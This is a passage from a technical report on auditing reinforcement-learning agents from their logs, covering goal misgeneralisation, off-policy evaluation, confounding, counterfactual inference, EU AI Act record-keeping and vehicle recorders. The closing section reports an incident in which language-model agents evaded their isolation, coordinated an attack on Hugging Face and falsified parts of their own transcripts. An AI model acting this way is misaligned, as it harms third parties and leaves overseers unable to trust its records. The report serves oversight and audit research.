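The first three steps depend on these operations being short in the chosen programming language, which seems reasonable for any ordinary language. The fourth is a conjecture, which Armstrong and Mindermann support with evidence that people disagree about what is rational and sometimes change their minds about it.

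They conclude that an observer needs *normative assumptions*, which are assumptions about the planner or the reward that can't come from behaviour alone. People must share some of these assumptions, since they often agree about what someone else is trying to do.

Engineers can rule out some explanations of an artificial agent's behaviour by reading its code. The junction agent's code shows that it picks the higher Q-value, which rules out a planner that picks the worst option. But the code doesn't show that the Q-values are right. Suppose most crossings of the ledge are safe and it is the better route, but the agent fell early in training and has avoided the ledge ever since. An observer who assumed the agent chose well would conclude that its reward penalised falls more heavily than it did.

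### The agent that ran past the coin

If a log includes the rewards, we don't have to infer them, but the log still doesn't show what the agent learned to pursue. In new conditions, an agent may keep its skills but use them to pursue a goal other than the one its designers intended. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of this problem, which is called *goal misgeneralisation*.

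Their best-known experiment used CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 for reaching the coin, which ends the episode. The researchers trained the agent with PPO for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels, always with the coin at the far right, next to a wall. They then tested it on levels with the coin in a random place. The agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

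No one could have learned this from the training log. If the reward of 10 had been for reaching the end of the level instead of touching the coin, every record would have been the same, because the two events always happened together. Exact replay would therefore produce the same agent, and every influence score would be the same. When the coin was no longer at the end of the level, the agent's behaviour depended on which goal its network and learning algorithm favoured. Langosco and colleagues expect them to favour substitute goals that are simpler than the intended one or that provide feedback more often.

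In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) call the substitute a *proxy goal*. They call a level *non-distinguishing* if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the true goal, so training on that level never discourages an agent from pursuing the proxy. All the CoinRun training levels were non-distinguishing.

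Identifying goal misgeneralisation also requires telling a wrong goal from incompetence. Langosco and colleagues compare how probable the agent's path is under a mixture of policies that pursue some goal and under a mixture of simple rules that respond only to what is directly in front of the agent. They count a policy as misgeneralising if the first mixture explains its path better and its reward is low. In a small grid, they constructed paths that headed for the goal's old location, and the method gave these a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed, compared with 0.07 for paths that mostly wandered at random.

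The method works only because it assumes that a goal-directed agent moves towards its goal with occasional random steps. Armstrong and Mindermann say an observer needs this kind of normative assumption. The definition also doesn't specify how low the reward has to be, as *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out.

### How many distinguishing episodes are enough

The obvious remedy is to train on levels that separate the goals. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agent pursued it far more reliably. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues repeated the CoinRun experiment with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of each level, and their agent then went for coins anywhere in the level.

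Other tasks need more variation. In a maze where a mouse searches for cheese, Langosco and colleagues always placed the cheese in the upper right corner, and the agent learned to go to that corner. They then let the cheese appear anywhere in a region around the corner, but the agent still relied on location until the region was quite large.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues varied the share of levels that distinguish the right goal from a proxy, from none to 10%, in three maze tasks. With standard training, the agent pursued the wrong goal in two of the tasks until the share reached about 10%. In the third, about 1% was enough. So an agent may not have learned the right goal even if its log contains evidence against the proxy.

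Suppose returns range from 0 to 1 and 1 level in 100 is distinguishing. An agent that always pursues the proxy then loses at most 0.01 in average return. Training rarely finds the exact optimum, and if it stops within 0.01 of the best possible average, it may produce this agent. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a general version of this result.

They instead choose training levels by *regret*, the difference between the best possible return in a level and the agent's return. An agent that pursues the proxy has high regret in distinguishing levels, so the algorithm selects more of them. In theory, minimising the worst-case regret prevents this kind of failure. In one task, all the regret-based methods learned the right goal with 1% distinguishing levels, while standard training needed about 10%.

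The strongest version worked in all three tasks whenever there were any distinguishing levels, but it calculated the best possible return exactly, which is seldom feasible outside such small mazes. In the most complex task, collecting keys to open chests, one version that estimated this return did worse than standard training. The method also requires correct rewards in the rare levels it selects.

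*CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation* (2023) takes another approach, in which the agent keeps learning in the test levels but receives no reward information there. The paper reports that this agent went for the coin. The extra information came from levels where the coin was not at the end of the level, so this result doesn't suggest that the original records were enough to tell the two goals apart.

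### Tests that separate rival goals

An auditor who can run the agent can set up a situation in which two possible goals require different actions. Langosco and colleagues did this to find out whether the CoinRun agent was moving right or heading for the wall at the end of the level. They made the wall passable, and in all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept going right.

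PPO's value estimates come from a second part of the network, the *critic*. The critic gave its highest values to states just before the wall, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference. A reader could infer from these estimates that the agent's goal was to reach the wall, but the agent ran straight through it. The value estimates in a PPO log can therefore be misleading evidence of an agent's goal.

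Such a test can rule out only goals that someone has thought of. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that other goals might also explain their agents' behavior. The coin may have had some effect on the CoinRun agent, because the agent missed it less often than one that couldn't see it would have.

It is also hard to guess which feature of a goal an agent has learned. In another maze, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line and then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, so it followed colour rather than shape.

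In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) found that shape usually mattered more than colour. Both teams trained image-reading networks with PPO in mazes, so a result from one set of agents is a poor guide to another, even when their training is similar.

Brown and Young's study is the most systematic of these tests. They trained 298 agents to reach objects with a particular colour and shape, either with one target throughout or with a second target in a later stage. They then tested every agent on all 276 pairs of 24 objects, with 100 episodes per pair. To check whether an agent's choices were consistent, they gave each object a score and modelled the probability of choosing A over B as

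$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\text{score}(A) - \text{score}(B))}}.$$

The researchers fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the rest. Across the 108 agents that had trained without distracting objects, the scores correctly predicted the agent's more frequent choice in 89.7% of the held-out pairs. Training had never required the agents to have consistent preferences between objects.

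The agents' preferences also depended on their earlier training. After training on a second target, an agent was still attracted to features of the first, even those the second lacked. An auditor who has only the log from the last stage of training will therefore miss part of the explanation.

Brown and Young also built a model that predicts these preferences from the sequence of training targets, without observing the agent. After they fitted the model to agents with one training stage, it predicted the preferences of agents with two. A version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well, so order seems to account for only a small part of the differences. Each agent had a single training run, and all used the same type of network in the same kind of maze, so we don't know how well the model would work elsewhere.

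Armstrong and Mindermann's argument applies even to these scores. If we reversed the sign of every score and assumed that the agent prefers objects with low scores, the formula would make exactly the same predictions about which object the agent will approach. Calling the scores the agent's "values" therefore still relies on an assumption about how it chooses.

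## Actions, situations and causes missing from the log

Langosco and colleagues learned what their coin-game agent pursued by moving the coin and running the agent again. An auditor who has only a log can't do that and must rely on the log's *coverage*, the extent to which it contains the states and actions a question is about. The agent may never have tried the relevant action or reached the relevant situation. The log may also omit something that affected the agent's choice or its outcome.

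### Valuing a route from another policy's records

"Why not the ledge?" is partly a question about how the ledge would have turned out. *Off-policy evaluation* estimates the return of one policy from records that a different policy collected. A standard method is *importance sampling*, which *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) credits to Precup and colleagues. It gives an episode more weight if the new policy would produce it more often than the old one did:

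$$\hat v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\,g_i, \qquad w_i = \prod_t \frac{\pi_e(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_b(a_t \mid s_t)}.$$

Here $g_i$ is the return of episode $i$, $\pi_e$ is the policy we want to evaluate, and $\pi_b$ is the policy that collected the log. The junction agent took the ledge in two of the three episodes, so we can estimate $\pi_b$ at J as 2/3 for the ledge and 1/3 for the detour. After J, only one action is available at each step, so the later steps don't change the weights.

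| Episode | Return | Weight for "always detour" | Weight for "always ledge" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: detour | 6 | 1 ÷ 1/3 = 3 | 0 |
| 2: ledge, safe crossing | 10 | 0 | 1 ÷ 2/3 = 1.5 |
| 3: ledge, fall | −10 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Estimated value | | 18/3 = 6 | (15 − 15)/3 = 0 |

The estimate of 6 for the detour comes from a single episode. If J also had a rope bridge that the agent never took, all three weights for "always bridge" would be 0, and the formula would give 0, the same value as for the ledge. As with the Q-values, the number doesn't show which route the agent has tried. A common variant, weighted importance sampling, divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of episodes. For the bridge it gives 0/0, which is undefined and so can't be mistaken for a real estimate of 0. More episodes from the same policy wouldn't help because, as *Learning Multi-Agent Orchestration* (2026)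 points out, if a policy never takes an action in some state, no number of its trajectories can identify the reward that follows.

Rare actions cause a different problem. The shares of 2/3 and 1/3 are only counts. Under the exploration scheme described earlier, the agent took the ledge with a probability of 0.05 in episode 2 and 0.95 in episode 3, so the safe crossing has a weight of 20 and the fall a weight of about 1.05. The resulting estimate for "always ledge" is about 63, even though no episode can return more than 10. Importance sampling is correct on average over many logs, but a rare event can dominate the result in any one log. The weighted variant gives 9, which is a possible return, but it depends just as heavily on the one safe crossing.

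Long episodes make this worse because the weight is a product over all the steps. If the old policy chose at random between two actions for 20 steps, only about one episode in a million would follow any particular route, and that episode would have a weight of about a million. Analysts often cap large weights or drop the poorly covered cases. *DOLCE* (2025) notes that these remedies typically change the population the estimate describes, which makes the estimate unsuitable if the question was about the poorly covered cases.

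Whether coverage is sufficient depends on the question. According to *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), evaluating a policy requires coverage only along that policy's own path. A log may therefore be good enough to evaluate the detour but not to find the best route. Coverage is harder to define when the estimate generalises between states. For example, records of a wet ledge and a dry bridge might together provide some information about a wet bridge. In *A Unifying View of Coverage in Linear Off-Policy Evaluation*, Amortila, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2026) write that the right notion of coverage has remained unclear even when the value is a simple linear function of the state's features. Their proposed measure also accounts for how the features change from step to step.

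### Finding the records that an estimate depends on

An estimate that depends on a few records is only as good as those records. Gottesman, Futoma and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretable Off-Policy Evaluation in Reinforcement Learning by Highlighting Influential Transitions*, find them so that experts can check them. They define the influence of record $j$ as the change in the estimate when they remove it, and compare its size with the estimate itself:

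$$I_j = \hat v_{-j} - \hat v, \qquad \tilde I_j = \frac{|I_j|}{|\hat v|}.$$

Unlike the influence scores in an earlier section, these measure a record's effect on an analyst's estimate, not on the agent.

For ordinary importance sampling, the influence of an episode is $(\hat v - w_j g_j)/(N-1)$. Removing episode 1 changes the estimate for "always detour" by (6 − 18)/2 = −6, which leaves 0. Removing episode 2 raises the estimate by 3, although that episode contains nothing about the detour, only because the formula divides by the number of episodes. The weighted variant would still give 6. Gottesman and colleagues likewise found that different estimators depended most on different trajectories in the same data, so a record may be flagged as much because of the choice of formula as because of the data.

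Their main experiments use *fitted Q-evaluation*. In the version they tested, the value of an action is the average, over similar records, of the reward plus the estimated value of continuing from the next state with the new policy. They flag any transition with an influence above 5% and then follow three rules:

1. If no transition exceeds the threshold, the estimate appears reliable, although it could still be wrong for other reasons.
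2. If some do, an expert checks whether they are typical. The analyst can then correct or remove faulty records, restrict the conclusion, or reject the estimate.
3. If an influential transition leads to a state where the log has no similar record of the new policy's next action, the log can't be used to evaluate the policy. This needs no expert, and the dead end shows what kind of data to collect.

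The researchers tried these rules on a cancer simulator, using a policy that gave chemotherapy for 15 months and then stopped. With plenty of data, nothing exceeded the threshold and the estimate was within 1% of the true value. With less data, the method found a dead end, and the error was 38%. In two other cases, patients responded partly at random. The flagged transitions looked typical in one, where the error was 8%, and clearly atypical in the other, where it was 23%. An expert should have been able to tell which of these two estimates was better, but the researchers only reasoned about what a clinician would see and didn't test it.

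The researchers worked with an intensive care doctor on real records of 346 patients with dangerously low blood pressure. The method flagged six of the 6,863 transitions in these records. One, with an influence of 29%, showed a sharp, untreated drop in blood pressure. The patient was alert and otherwise stable, so the doctor judged the drop to be a measurement error or a harmless dip. In another, a patient deteriorated suddenly but the record showed treatment only in the next time step, which the doctor attributed to a wrong time stamp. After the researchers corrected these two records, neither transition exceeded the threshold for flagging.

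This is a practical way to find errors, since nobody could check all 6,863 transitions by hand. But there was no true value to compare the estimate with, so we don't know whether the corrections made it more accurate.

Data on the effects of untried actions can only come from trying them. An agent can take each available action with a small known probability, and the log should record that probability so that analysts don't have to estimate it from counts. If an action is too dangerous to try in the real environment, engineers can test it in a simulator, but the result will only be as accurate as the simulator.

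### Situations the agent never reached

Even an agent that tries every action at J may later have to act somewhere else. *Distribution shift* is a difference between the situations in the log and those in which people use the agent. Frost, Watkins and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories*, argue that even the most informative clips from training may reveal little about behaviour after such a shift. Better rules for selecting clips don't solve this, because they can only choose among situations the agent has already visited.

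One remedy for missing situations is to take the agent somewhere new and record what it does. Researchers run the agent in its training environment and pause it at a random point. A second policy, which only explores, takes over for a fixed number of steps. The original agent then resumes control, and users watch videos of its behavior. Because the explorer uses ordinary actions, the states it leads to are all reachable, which might not be true of states chosen at random.

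The method works best for changes in the starting position. It should also work if the change doesn't affect how the agent perceives its surroundings, or if the environment behaves differently in only a few places. It probably won't help if the new situation can't be reached from the training environment or if the physics change everywhere.

The researchers tested the method online with an agent in a small world of four connected rooms. In one task, the agent had learned to reach its goal from one room but usually failed from another. Participants watched ten videos and then chose which of three continuations showed the agent starting in the unfamiliar room. In the other task, they predicted whether an agent would succeed from a given starting point.

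| Videos shown | Identified the agent's behaviour | Predicted success or failure |
|---|---|---|
| Random clips from training | 4% | 63% |
| Clips of critical states from training | 15% | 64% |
| Clips after exploration | 36% | 69% |

The new method was significantly better on the first task but not on the second, where its 36% was hardly above the 33% expected from guessing and each group had only ten people. The other two groups scored very low on the second task, presumably because they had seen the agent succeed and so chose the wrong answer showing a policy that always succeeded in the new room. Clips from training therefore misled people about the new situation, and the explored clips did little more than prevent this.

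Frost and colleagues also programmed the exploring policy by hand to cover the rooms evenly. In a larger environment, the policy would have to learn to explore and might miss the places that matter.

### Explanations computed from an old replay buffer

Distribution shift can also distort an explanation of a familiar state. Beechey and Şimşek (2025), in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, explain an agent's choices with *Shapley values*, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors. Here the contributors are the features of a state, and the result is the probability of an action. For each set of features $C$, the method works out how likely the action would be if only those features were known:

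$$\tilde\pi_s^a(C) = \mathbb{E}\big[\pi(S,a) \mid S^C = s^C\big].$$

When only some features of a state $s$ are known, the action's expected probability is its average over all states $S$ that share those features with $s$, weighted by how often the agent visits them. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in this expected probability when the feature is added to the known ones, taken over every order in which the features could be added.

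The weighting makes the explanation depend on where the agent has been. In the earlier case, an agent at J chose the detour exactly when the ledge was wet. Suppose it looks only at wetness and the ledge is wet on half of its visits. The table gives two explanations of its choice of the detour on a wet night, each based on a different set of visits.

| Known features | Wet every night, dry every day | Wetness unrelated to darkness |
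|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Dark | 1 | 0.5 |
| Wet | 1 | 1 |
| Dark and wet | 1 | 1 |
| **Shapley value of "dark"** | 0.25 | 0 |
| **Shapley value of "wet"** | 0.25 | 0.5 |

The policy is the same in both columns, but with the first set of visits darkness gets half the credit for a choice it doesn't affect.

The visits should therefore come from the policy that we want to explain. A replay buffer contains records from many older policies, which visited states in different proportions. Beechey and Şimşek correct for this by weighting each record's contribution to the training of their explanation models by

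$$\frac{\pi(s_t,a_t)}{\pi_t(s_t,a_t)},$$

the probability of the recorded action under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy of the time. They tested the correction on a version of the code-breaking game Mastermind with only 53 states, where they could calculate the exact answer. It reduced the error, but new records from the current policy gave more accurate results. One reason may be that the ratio covers only the action taken in a state and not the earlier actions that led there, which determine how often the agent reaches it. The correction also can't supply states that the buffer lacks. If the buffer has no dry nights, no weighting will add them.

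The most useful extra evidence about situations the agent hasn't visited comes from new runs of the current policy, started from the conditions in which people will use it. If new runs aren't possible, engineers can at least compare the states in the deployment log with those in the training log and treat explanations of unfamiliar states as untested.

### A cause that the agent saw and the log omits

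A log can mislead even when it contains many records of the relevant action in the relevant state. Suppose an agent at J can sense the wind, but the log doesn't record it. Over 100 visits, half of them windy, the agent usually takes the ledge in calm weather and the detour in wind.

| Weather | Visits | Ledge taken | Falls | Average return on the ledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 50 | 45 | 0 | 10 |
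| Windy | 50 | 5 | 4 | −6 |
| All, as logged | 100 | 50 | 4 | 8.4 |

An auditor who sees only the last row might conclude that the agent should always take the ledge, because it returned 8.4 on average and the detour returned 6. But an agent that always took the ledge would average 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−6) = 2. The logged average is higher because the agent usually avoided the ledge when the wind made it dangerous. The wind affects both the choice and the outcome, which statisticians call *confounding*, so the logged outcomes don't show what the action would do in general. More records of the same kind would make the auditor more confident in the wrong figure without correcting it.

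Importance sampling gives the same wrong estimate, 8.4, if the auditor estimates the probabilities from the log. The agent took the ledge on half its visits, so every crossing gets a weight of 2. If the log had stored the agent's actual probabilities of taking the ledge, 0.9 in calm weather and 0.1 in wind, the weights would be 1/0.9 for calm crossings and 10 for windy ones. The estimate would then be (500 − 300)/100 = 2, which is correct even though the log still omits the wind. The stored probabilities would also show that the agent's choices weren't arbitrary, but only a record of the wind could explain why it chose the detour on a particular day.

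Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, show the same danger in a simulation of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The simulated doctors knew four vital signs and whether the patient had diabetes, as 20% did. The researchers recorded 1,000 patients, hid their diabetes status and glucose levels, and learned a new treatment policy from the remaining data. They then estimated how well the policy would perform, using weighted importance sampling and a model fitted to the log. Both estimates put it above the doctors' policy, but it did worse than the doctors' when the researchers ran it on new simulated patients.

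The cause became clear from looking at individual patients who had died but whom the model expected to recover under the new policy. In one case, the policy would have stopped treatment while the patient's glucose was dangerously low. In the log, patients usually went home when treatment stopped and their other three vital signs were normal, because low glucose was fairly rare. The model could not recognise the exceptions, but a doctor with the patient's full chart could.

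The direct remedy for a missing cause is to record everything the agent receives as input. This isn't enough when people choose the actions, as in a hospital, because they may act on things that no sensor records. An experiment that assigns actions at random avoids the problem, because an unrecorded cause then can't influence which action is chosen.

### Agents that remember

Sometimes the missing cause is inside the agent. A recurrent neural network carries numbers from one step to the next as its memory. Suppose a sign on the path to J sometimes warns of a storm. The agent's surroundings at J look the same either way, but its memory differs, so it takes the detour after a warning and the ledge otherwise. The records at J would show two actions in the same state, and someone who assumed that the agent acted only on the current state would think it chose at random.

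The causal model that Oberst and Sontag use allows for this, because each action depends on the whole history of observations and actions. Such a history can often replace a record of the memory. If engineers have the network and the complete episode in order, they can recompute the memory at each step by feeding the network the recorded observations again. If a replay buffer stores the steps separately or the start of the episode is missing, they can't do this and have to log the memory as well. Engineers can also test the memory's effect directly by giving the agent the same view of J with the memory from a different episode.

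### Would it have fallen that time?

Suppose engineers have now tried the rope bridge many times and found that the agent falls half the time, just as it does from the ledge. In episode 3, the agent fell from the ledge. Even with exact transition probabilities, the engineers can't tell whether it would have fallen if it had taken the bridge that time.

| What causes the falls | Falls from the ledge | Falls from the bridge | Chance that the agent would have fallen from the bridge in episode 3 |
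|---|---|---|---|
| The same gusts hit both | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Unrelated causes | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| An east wind hits the ledge, a west wind the bridge | 50% | 50% | 0% |

All three explanations predict the same records. The agent can take only one route at a time, so without a measurement of the wind no amount of further testing would tell them apart. (The question would be easy if we asked about a route that never fails.)

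Researchers use a *structural causal model* to define precisely what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. The model writes the next state as $s' = f(s,a,u)$, where $u$ stands for all the chance factors at that step. Researchers infer what $u$ could have been from what happened, change the action, and apply $f$ again with the same $u$. Choosing $f$ is difficult because many different functions produce the same transition probabilities.

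Oberst and Sontag demonstrate this with an example in which one action leads to outcomes 1 to 4 with probabilities 0.25, 0.25, 0.3 and 0.2, and another with probabilities 0, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5. The first action was taken and led to outcome 2. The second action would have led to outcome 3 or outcome 4, depending on how the model turns a random number into an outcome. Outcome 3 seems odd, because it is less likely under the second action than under the first, while outcome 2 is equally likely under both.

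They rule out such answers with an assumption they call *counterfactual stability*. If outcome $i$ occurred, the other action could have led to a different outcome $j$ only if

$$\frac{p'_j}{p_j} > \frac{p'_i}{p_i},$$

where $p$ and $p'$ are the probabilities under the actual and the alternative action. In the example, the ratio is 1 for outcome 2, about 0.83 for outcome 3 and 2.5 for outcome 4, so only outcomes 2 and 4 remain possible. To calculate an answer, they use the *Gumbel-max* model, which satisfies this assumption. It adds a random number $g_j$ to the logarithm of each outcome's probability and selects the outcome with the highest total. For the counterfactual, it keeps random numbers consistent with what happened and changes only the probabilities.

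The stability assumption is reasonable for many medical questions, but it can imply more than the data support. The ledge and the bridge have identical probabilities, so if "fallen" is the same state for both, stability implies that the agent would certainly have fallen from the bridge. That is correct if the same gusts hit both routes and wrong if the causes are unrelated. Oberst and Sontag acknowledge that data can't test the assumption and recommend checking how much the results depend on the choice of model.

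Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2025), in *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes*, calculate the range of answers across all compatible causal models. For the bridge, the probability that the same chance factors would make the agent fall whichever route it took can be anything from 0 to 0.5. Dividing by the ledge's 0.5 probability of a fall gives a range from 0 to 1, so without further assumptions the records don't narrow down the answer at all.

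Assuming both stability and *counterfactual monotonicity* narrows the ranges. Monotonicity means that an outcome that occurred can't become less likely in the counterfactual, and one that could have occurred but didn't can't become more likely. In one of the paper's examples, an outcome has an ordinary probability of 0.6, which the Gumbel-max model raises to 0.65 after a transition in which that outcome was possible but did not occur. The range is again from 0 to 1 without extra assumptions, but exactly 0.6 with both. That precision comes from the assumptions, not from additional evidence, and at the bridge they would again make a fall certain.

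The transition probabilities may be uncertain as well. Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2026), in *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties*, replace each one with an interval estimated from the log, then calculate bounds that hold for every set of probabilities within those intervals and every causal model that meets their assumptions. They also look for the fewest changes to the actions that would have achieved a desired return in all these cases. Our log has one fall in two attempts, which gives a standard 95% interval of about 1% to 99% for the chance of a fall, so an answer about the ledge that allowed for this uncertainty would be almost as vague as one given without a log.

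These bounds still assume that no unrecorded factor influenced the agent's choices, so a hidden wind would undermine them too. Measuring the wind at each step would help with both problems, because it would show which gusts occurred in episode 3. In a simulator, engineers can save the random numbers and rerun the episode with a different action, as long as the program still uses each number for the same event. In the real world, some chance factors will always go unmeasured. Repeated trials can then show how often the agent falls from the bridge, but not whether it would have fallen in episode 3 had it acted differently.

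## Auditing deployed agents from their records

Most audits start with what the agent did and whether it was allowed to do it. An auditor can often answer both questions from a deployment log without a theory of the agent's reasons, but may never learn whether the agent would have fallen if it had taken a different route.

### What a deployment log can settle

In a complete log, each record's next state is the starting state of the following record, unless the episode ended. If a junction log has (J, ledge, E, 0) followed by (D, on, end, +6), something is missing or out of place, because the first record ends in E and the second starts in D. Two whole episodes in the wrong order would pass this test, so the auditor also needs timestamps or step numbers.

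Suppose the operator forbids the agent from using the ledge in wet weather. A simple search can find every recorded breach if the log includes the weather, but not if it only has "J". A rule against "needless risks" is harder to check, because someone first has to decide which risks are needless.

The auditor can also calculate the reward for each record from the operator's stated rule and compare it with the logged reward. If a safe arrival by the detour should earn +6 and the log has +5, either the stated rule or the record is wrong. Falls from the ledge are harder to check because the log does not label them, so a reward of −10 might also come from a faulty sensor. Comparing rewards is not always possible because many deployed agents receive none.

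None of this explains why the agent took the ledge on a wet day. The table shows which kinds of access help with each of the four senses of "reason" from the start of this report.

| Access | Past experience behind the choice | Expected outcome | Goal | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment log, four basic fields | No | No, only what followed | Several candidates | No |
| Deployment log with stored values or written reasoning | No | Partly | Candidates, including any the agent wrote down | Only the final comparison, if the log has a value for each action |
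| Training log with settings and update order | Yes for tables, estimates for neural networks | Yes for tables, if the auditor recomputes a belief map | Several candidates | Yes for tables |
| A copy of the agent to run | No | What would probably happen now | The best evidence, from tests that separate rival goals | Which inputs change the action |
| The network's weights and activations | No | Its value estimates, if it makes any | Not by themselves | Yes, but hard to interpret |

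Computing influence scores for neural networks also requires the weights from earlier rounds of training. An auditor with a running copy of the agent and no training log can learn a lot about what the agent does, but not which experiences caused that behavior.

### Records required by the EU AI Act

The European Union's 2024 AI Act requires record-keeping for systems it classes as high-risk. These systems are used either for certain purposes listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and biometric identification, or in products covered by the safety laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices.

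Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically "over the lifetime of the system" (European Commission, *Article 12*). The logs must cover events that help people identify risks and substantial modifications, monitor the product after its sale and monitor its operation. Article 19 applies to providers, the organisations that develop a system or market it under their own name. They must keep the logs they control for a period suited to the system's purpose and for at least six months, unless other laws provide otherwise (text reproduced by the Future of Life Institute). BAUER GROUP's *Record-Keeping* summarises Article 26(6) as setting the same six-month minimum for organisations that use the system.

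None of these duties applies yet. In July 2026 the European Union amended the Act to postpone Articles 12 and 19 and the six-month rule in Article 26, without changing their wording. According to Holistic AI's *Article 113*, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to the products in Annex I. The original dates were August 2026 and August 2027.

The amendment also affects which products the duties will cover. Most of the Act, including Articles 12, 19 and 26, does not apply directly to products in Section B of Annex I, such as cars and aircraft. Machinery, including industrial robots, has now moved to Section B. Holistic AI's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* explains that the European Commission must instead write the high-risk requirements into the machinery rules, and these should apply by 2 August 2028. Those requirements include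 Articles 12 and 19 but not Article 26, so it isn't clear that a factory will have to keep its robots' logs. For products still in Section A, the Commission may limit Articles 12 and 19 where product law already gives equivalent protection.

Article 12 sets a fixed minimum of fields to log only for remote biometric identification systems. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 12* lists these as the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. BAUER GROUP's draft documentation misreads the article by presenting nearly the same list as the minimum for every high-risk system.

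Engineers therefore must decide which events are "relevant". appliedAI Institute's *Record-Keeping* interprets Article 12 broadly and recommends that engineers log each output, track experiments so they can trace behaviour to the training data, and give each dataset a unique identifier. These records would preserve part of what an explanation from the training log requires. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026) argues that the usual fields, such as inputs, outputs, tool calls and model versions, are insufficient when people and AI systems work together, because many serious failures come from confusion over who was responsible for what.

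A reinforcement learning agent could meet a narrow reading of these duties and still be impossible to explain. Articles 12 and 19 don't mention transition records from training, and it is unclear whether a system's "lifetime" includes training at all. The six-month minimum is also short. If an agent was trained two years before an accident, its owner might have every deployment record from the past six months but none of the records the agent learned from.

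### Recorders in vehicles and robots

Cars already carry two kinds of recorder. An *event data recorder* stores information such as speed and braking for a few seconds around a collision, and EU law has required one in all new cars since July 2024. UN Regulation No. 157, which covers systems that take over driving in a motorway lane, requires a *data storage system for automated driving*. This recorder logs when the driving system switches on or off, prompts the driver to take over, starts an emergency manoeuvre or detects a serious fault. Each entry has a date and time and, where appropriate, a reason.

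That reason is a category, such as the driver turning the wheel or the system reaching a planned exit. It helps establish who was driving, which is the recorder's main purpose, but it doesn't show why a neural network selected one manoeuvre over another. Neither rule requires the recorder to save the camera or radar images that the system used to make its choice.

In *The Case for an Ethical Black Box* (2017), Winfield and Jirotka proposed a device like an aircraft's flight recorder for robots and other autonomous systems. It would continuously record sensor data and relevant information about the robot's internal status, so that investigators could find out how and why an accident happened. How useful these records would be for explanation depends on what counts as internal status. For the junction agent, the most useful entry would be the pair of Q-values, 1.5 and 0.

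| Record | Contents | Still missing for an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, most high-risk systems | Events relevant to risk and monitoring | States, available actions, probabilities and rewards, unless the provider adds them |
| EU AI Act, remote biometric identification | Times, database, matching input, people who verified the result | How strongly the system favoured this match over others |
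| Automated-driving recorder | Changes of control, emergency manoeuvres, faults, reason codes | Sensor input, rejected manoeuvres and their values |
| Event data recorder | Speed, braking and similar data around a collision | Sensor input, and all driving without a collision |
| Ethical black box | Sensor data and internal status, recorded continuously | Rewards and action values, unless "internal status" includes them |

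All of these are deployment records, so none of them would make exact replay possible.

### Transcripts of language-model agents

A *language-model agent* is a language model that carries out tasks by writing commands, called tool calls, and reading their results. Many of these agents learn partly by reinforcement learning. The state is roughly the text so far, the action is the next piece of text, and the next state includes whatever the tool returned. A *transcript* is therefore a trajectory recorded as text. It often also contains the model's *chain of thought*, which is the reasoning it writes before acting, and any messages it exchanged with other agents.

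The most detailed public audit of such transcripts followed an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test of their cybersecurity skills. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI's offices and report their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, worked with them under contract.

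The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another but had found a way to exchange messages. About 1,200 agents used the main message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. The investigators had more than 70,000 of the messages and files the agents exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts with the original chains of thought. Around 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model.

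The investigators first worked with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. When they tried to trace a sample of messages to the agents that wrote them, most of those agents' transcripts were missing from the set. OpenAI repeated the check and estimated that the set covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity. It then supplied every transcript from the period that mentioned the message board. With this larger set, the investigators traced 93 of 100 sampled messages to the exact action that sent them, and six more to a likely author. They did not learn that some agents had successfully falsified parts of their own transcripts until they had the larger set.

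They also had to reconstruct the order of events, because each transcript gave times only for its start and end. They found moments when an agent saw a clock, then estimated the times in between. To test the estimates, they hid known times and predicted them. The median error across about 139,000 cases was 12 seconds, but the largest was about nine hours. The estimates are accurate enough for a timeline of the incident, but not for deciding which of two agents acted first where clock readings are rare.

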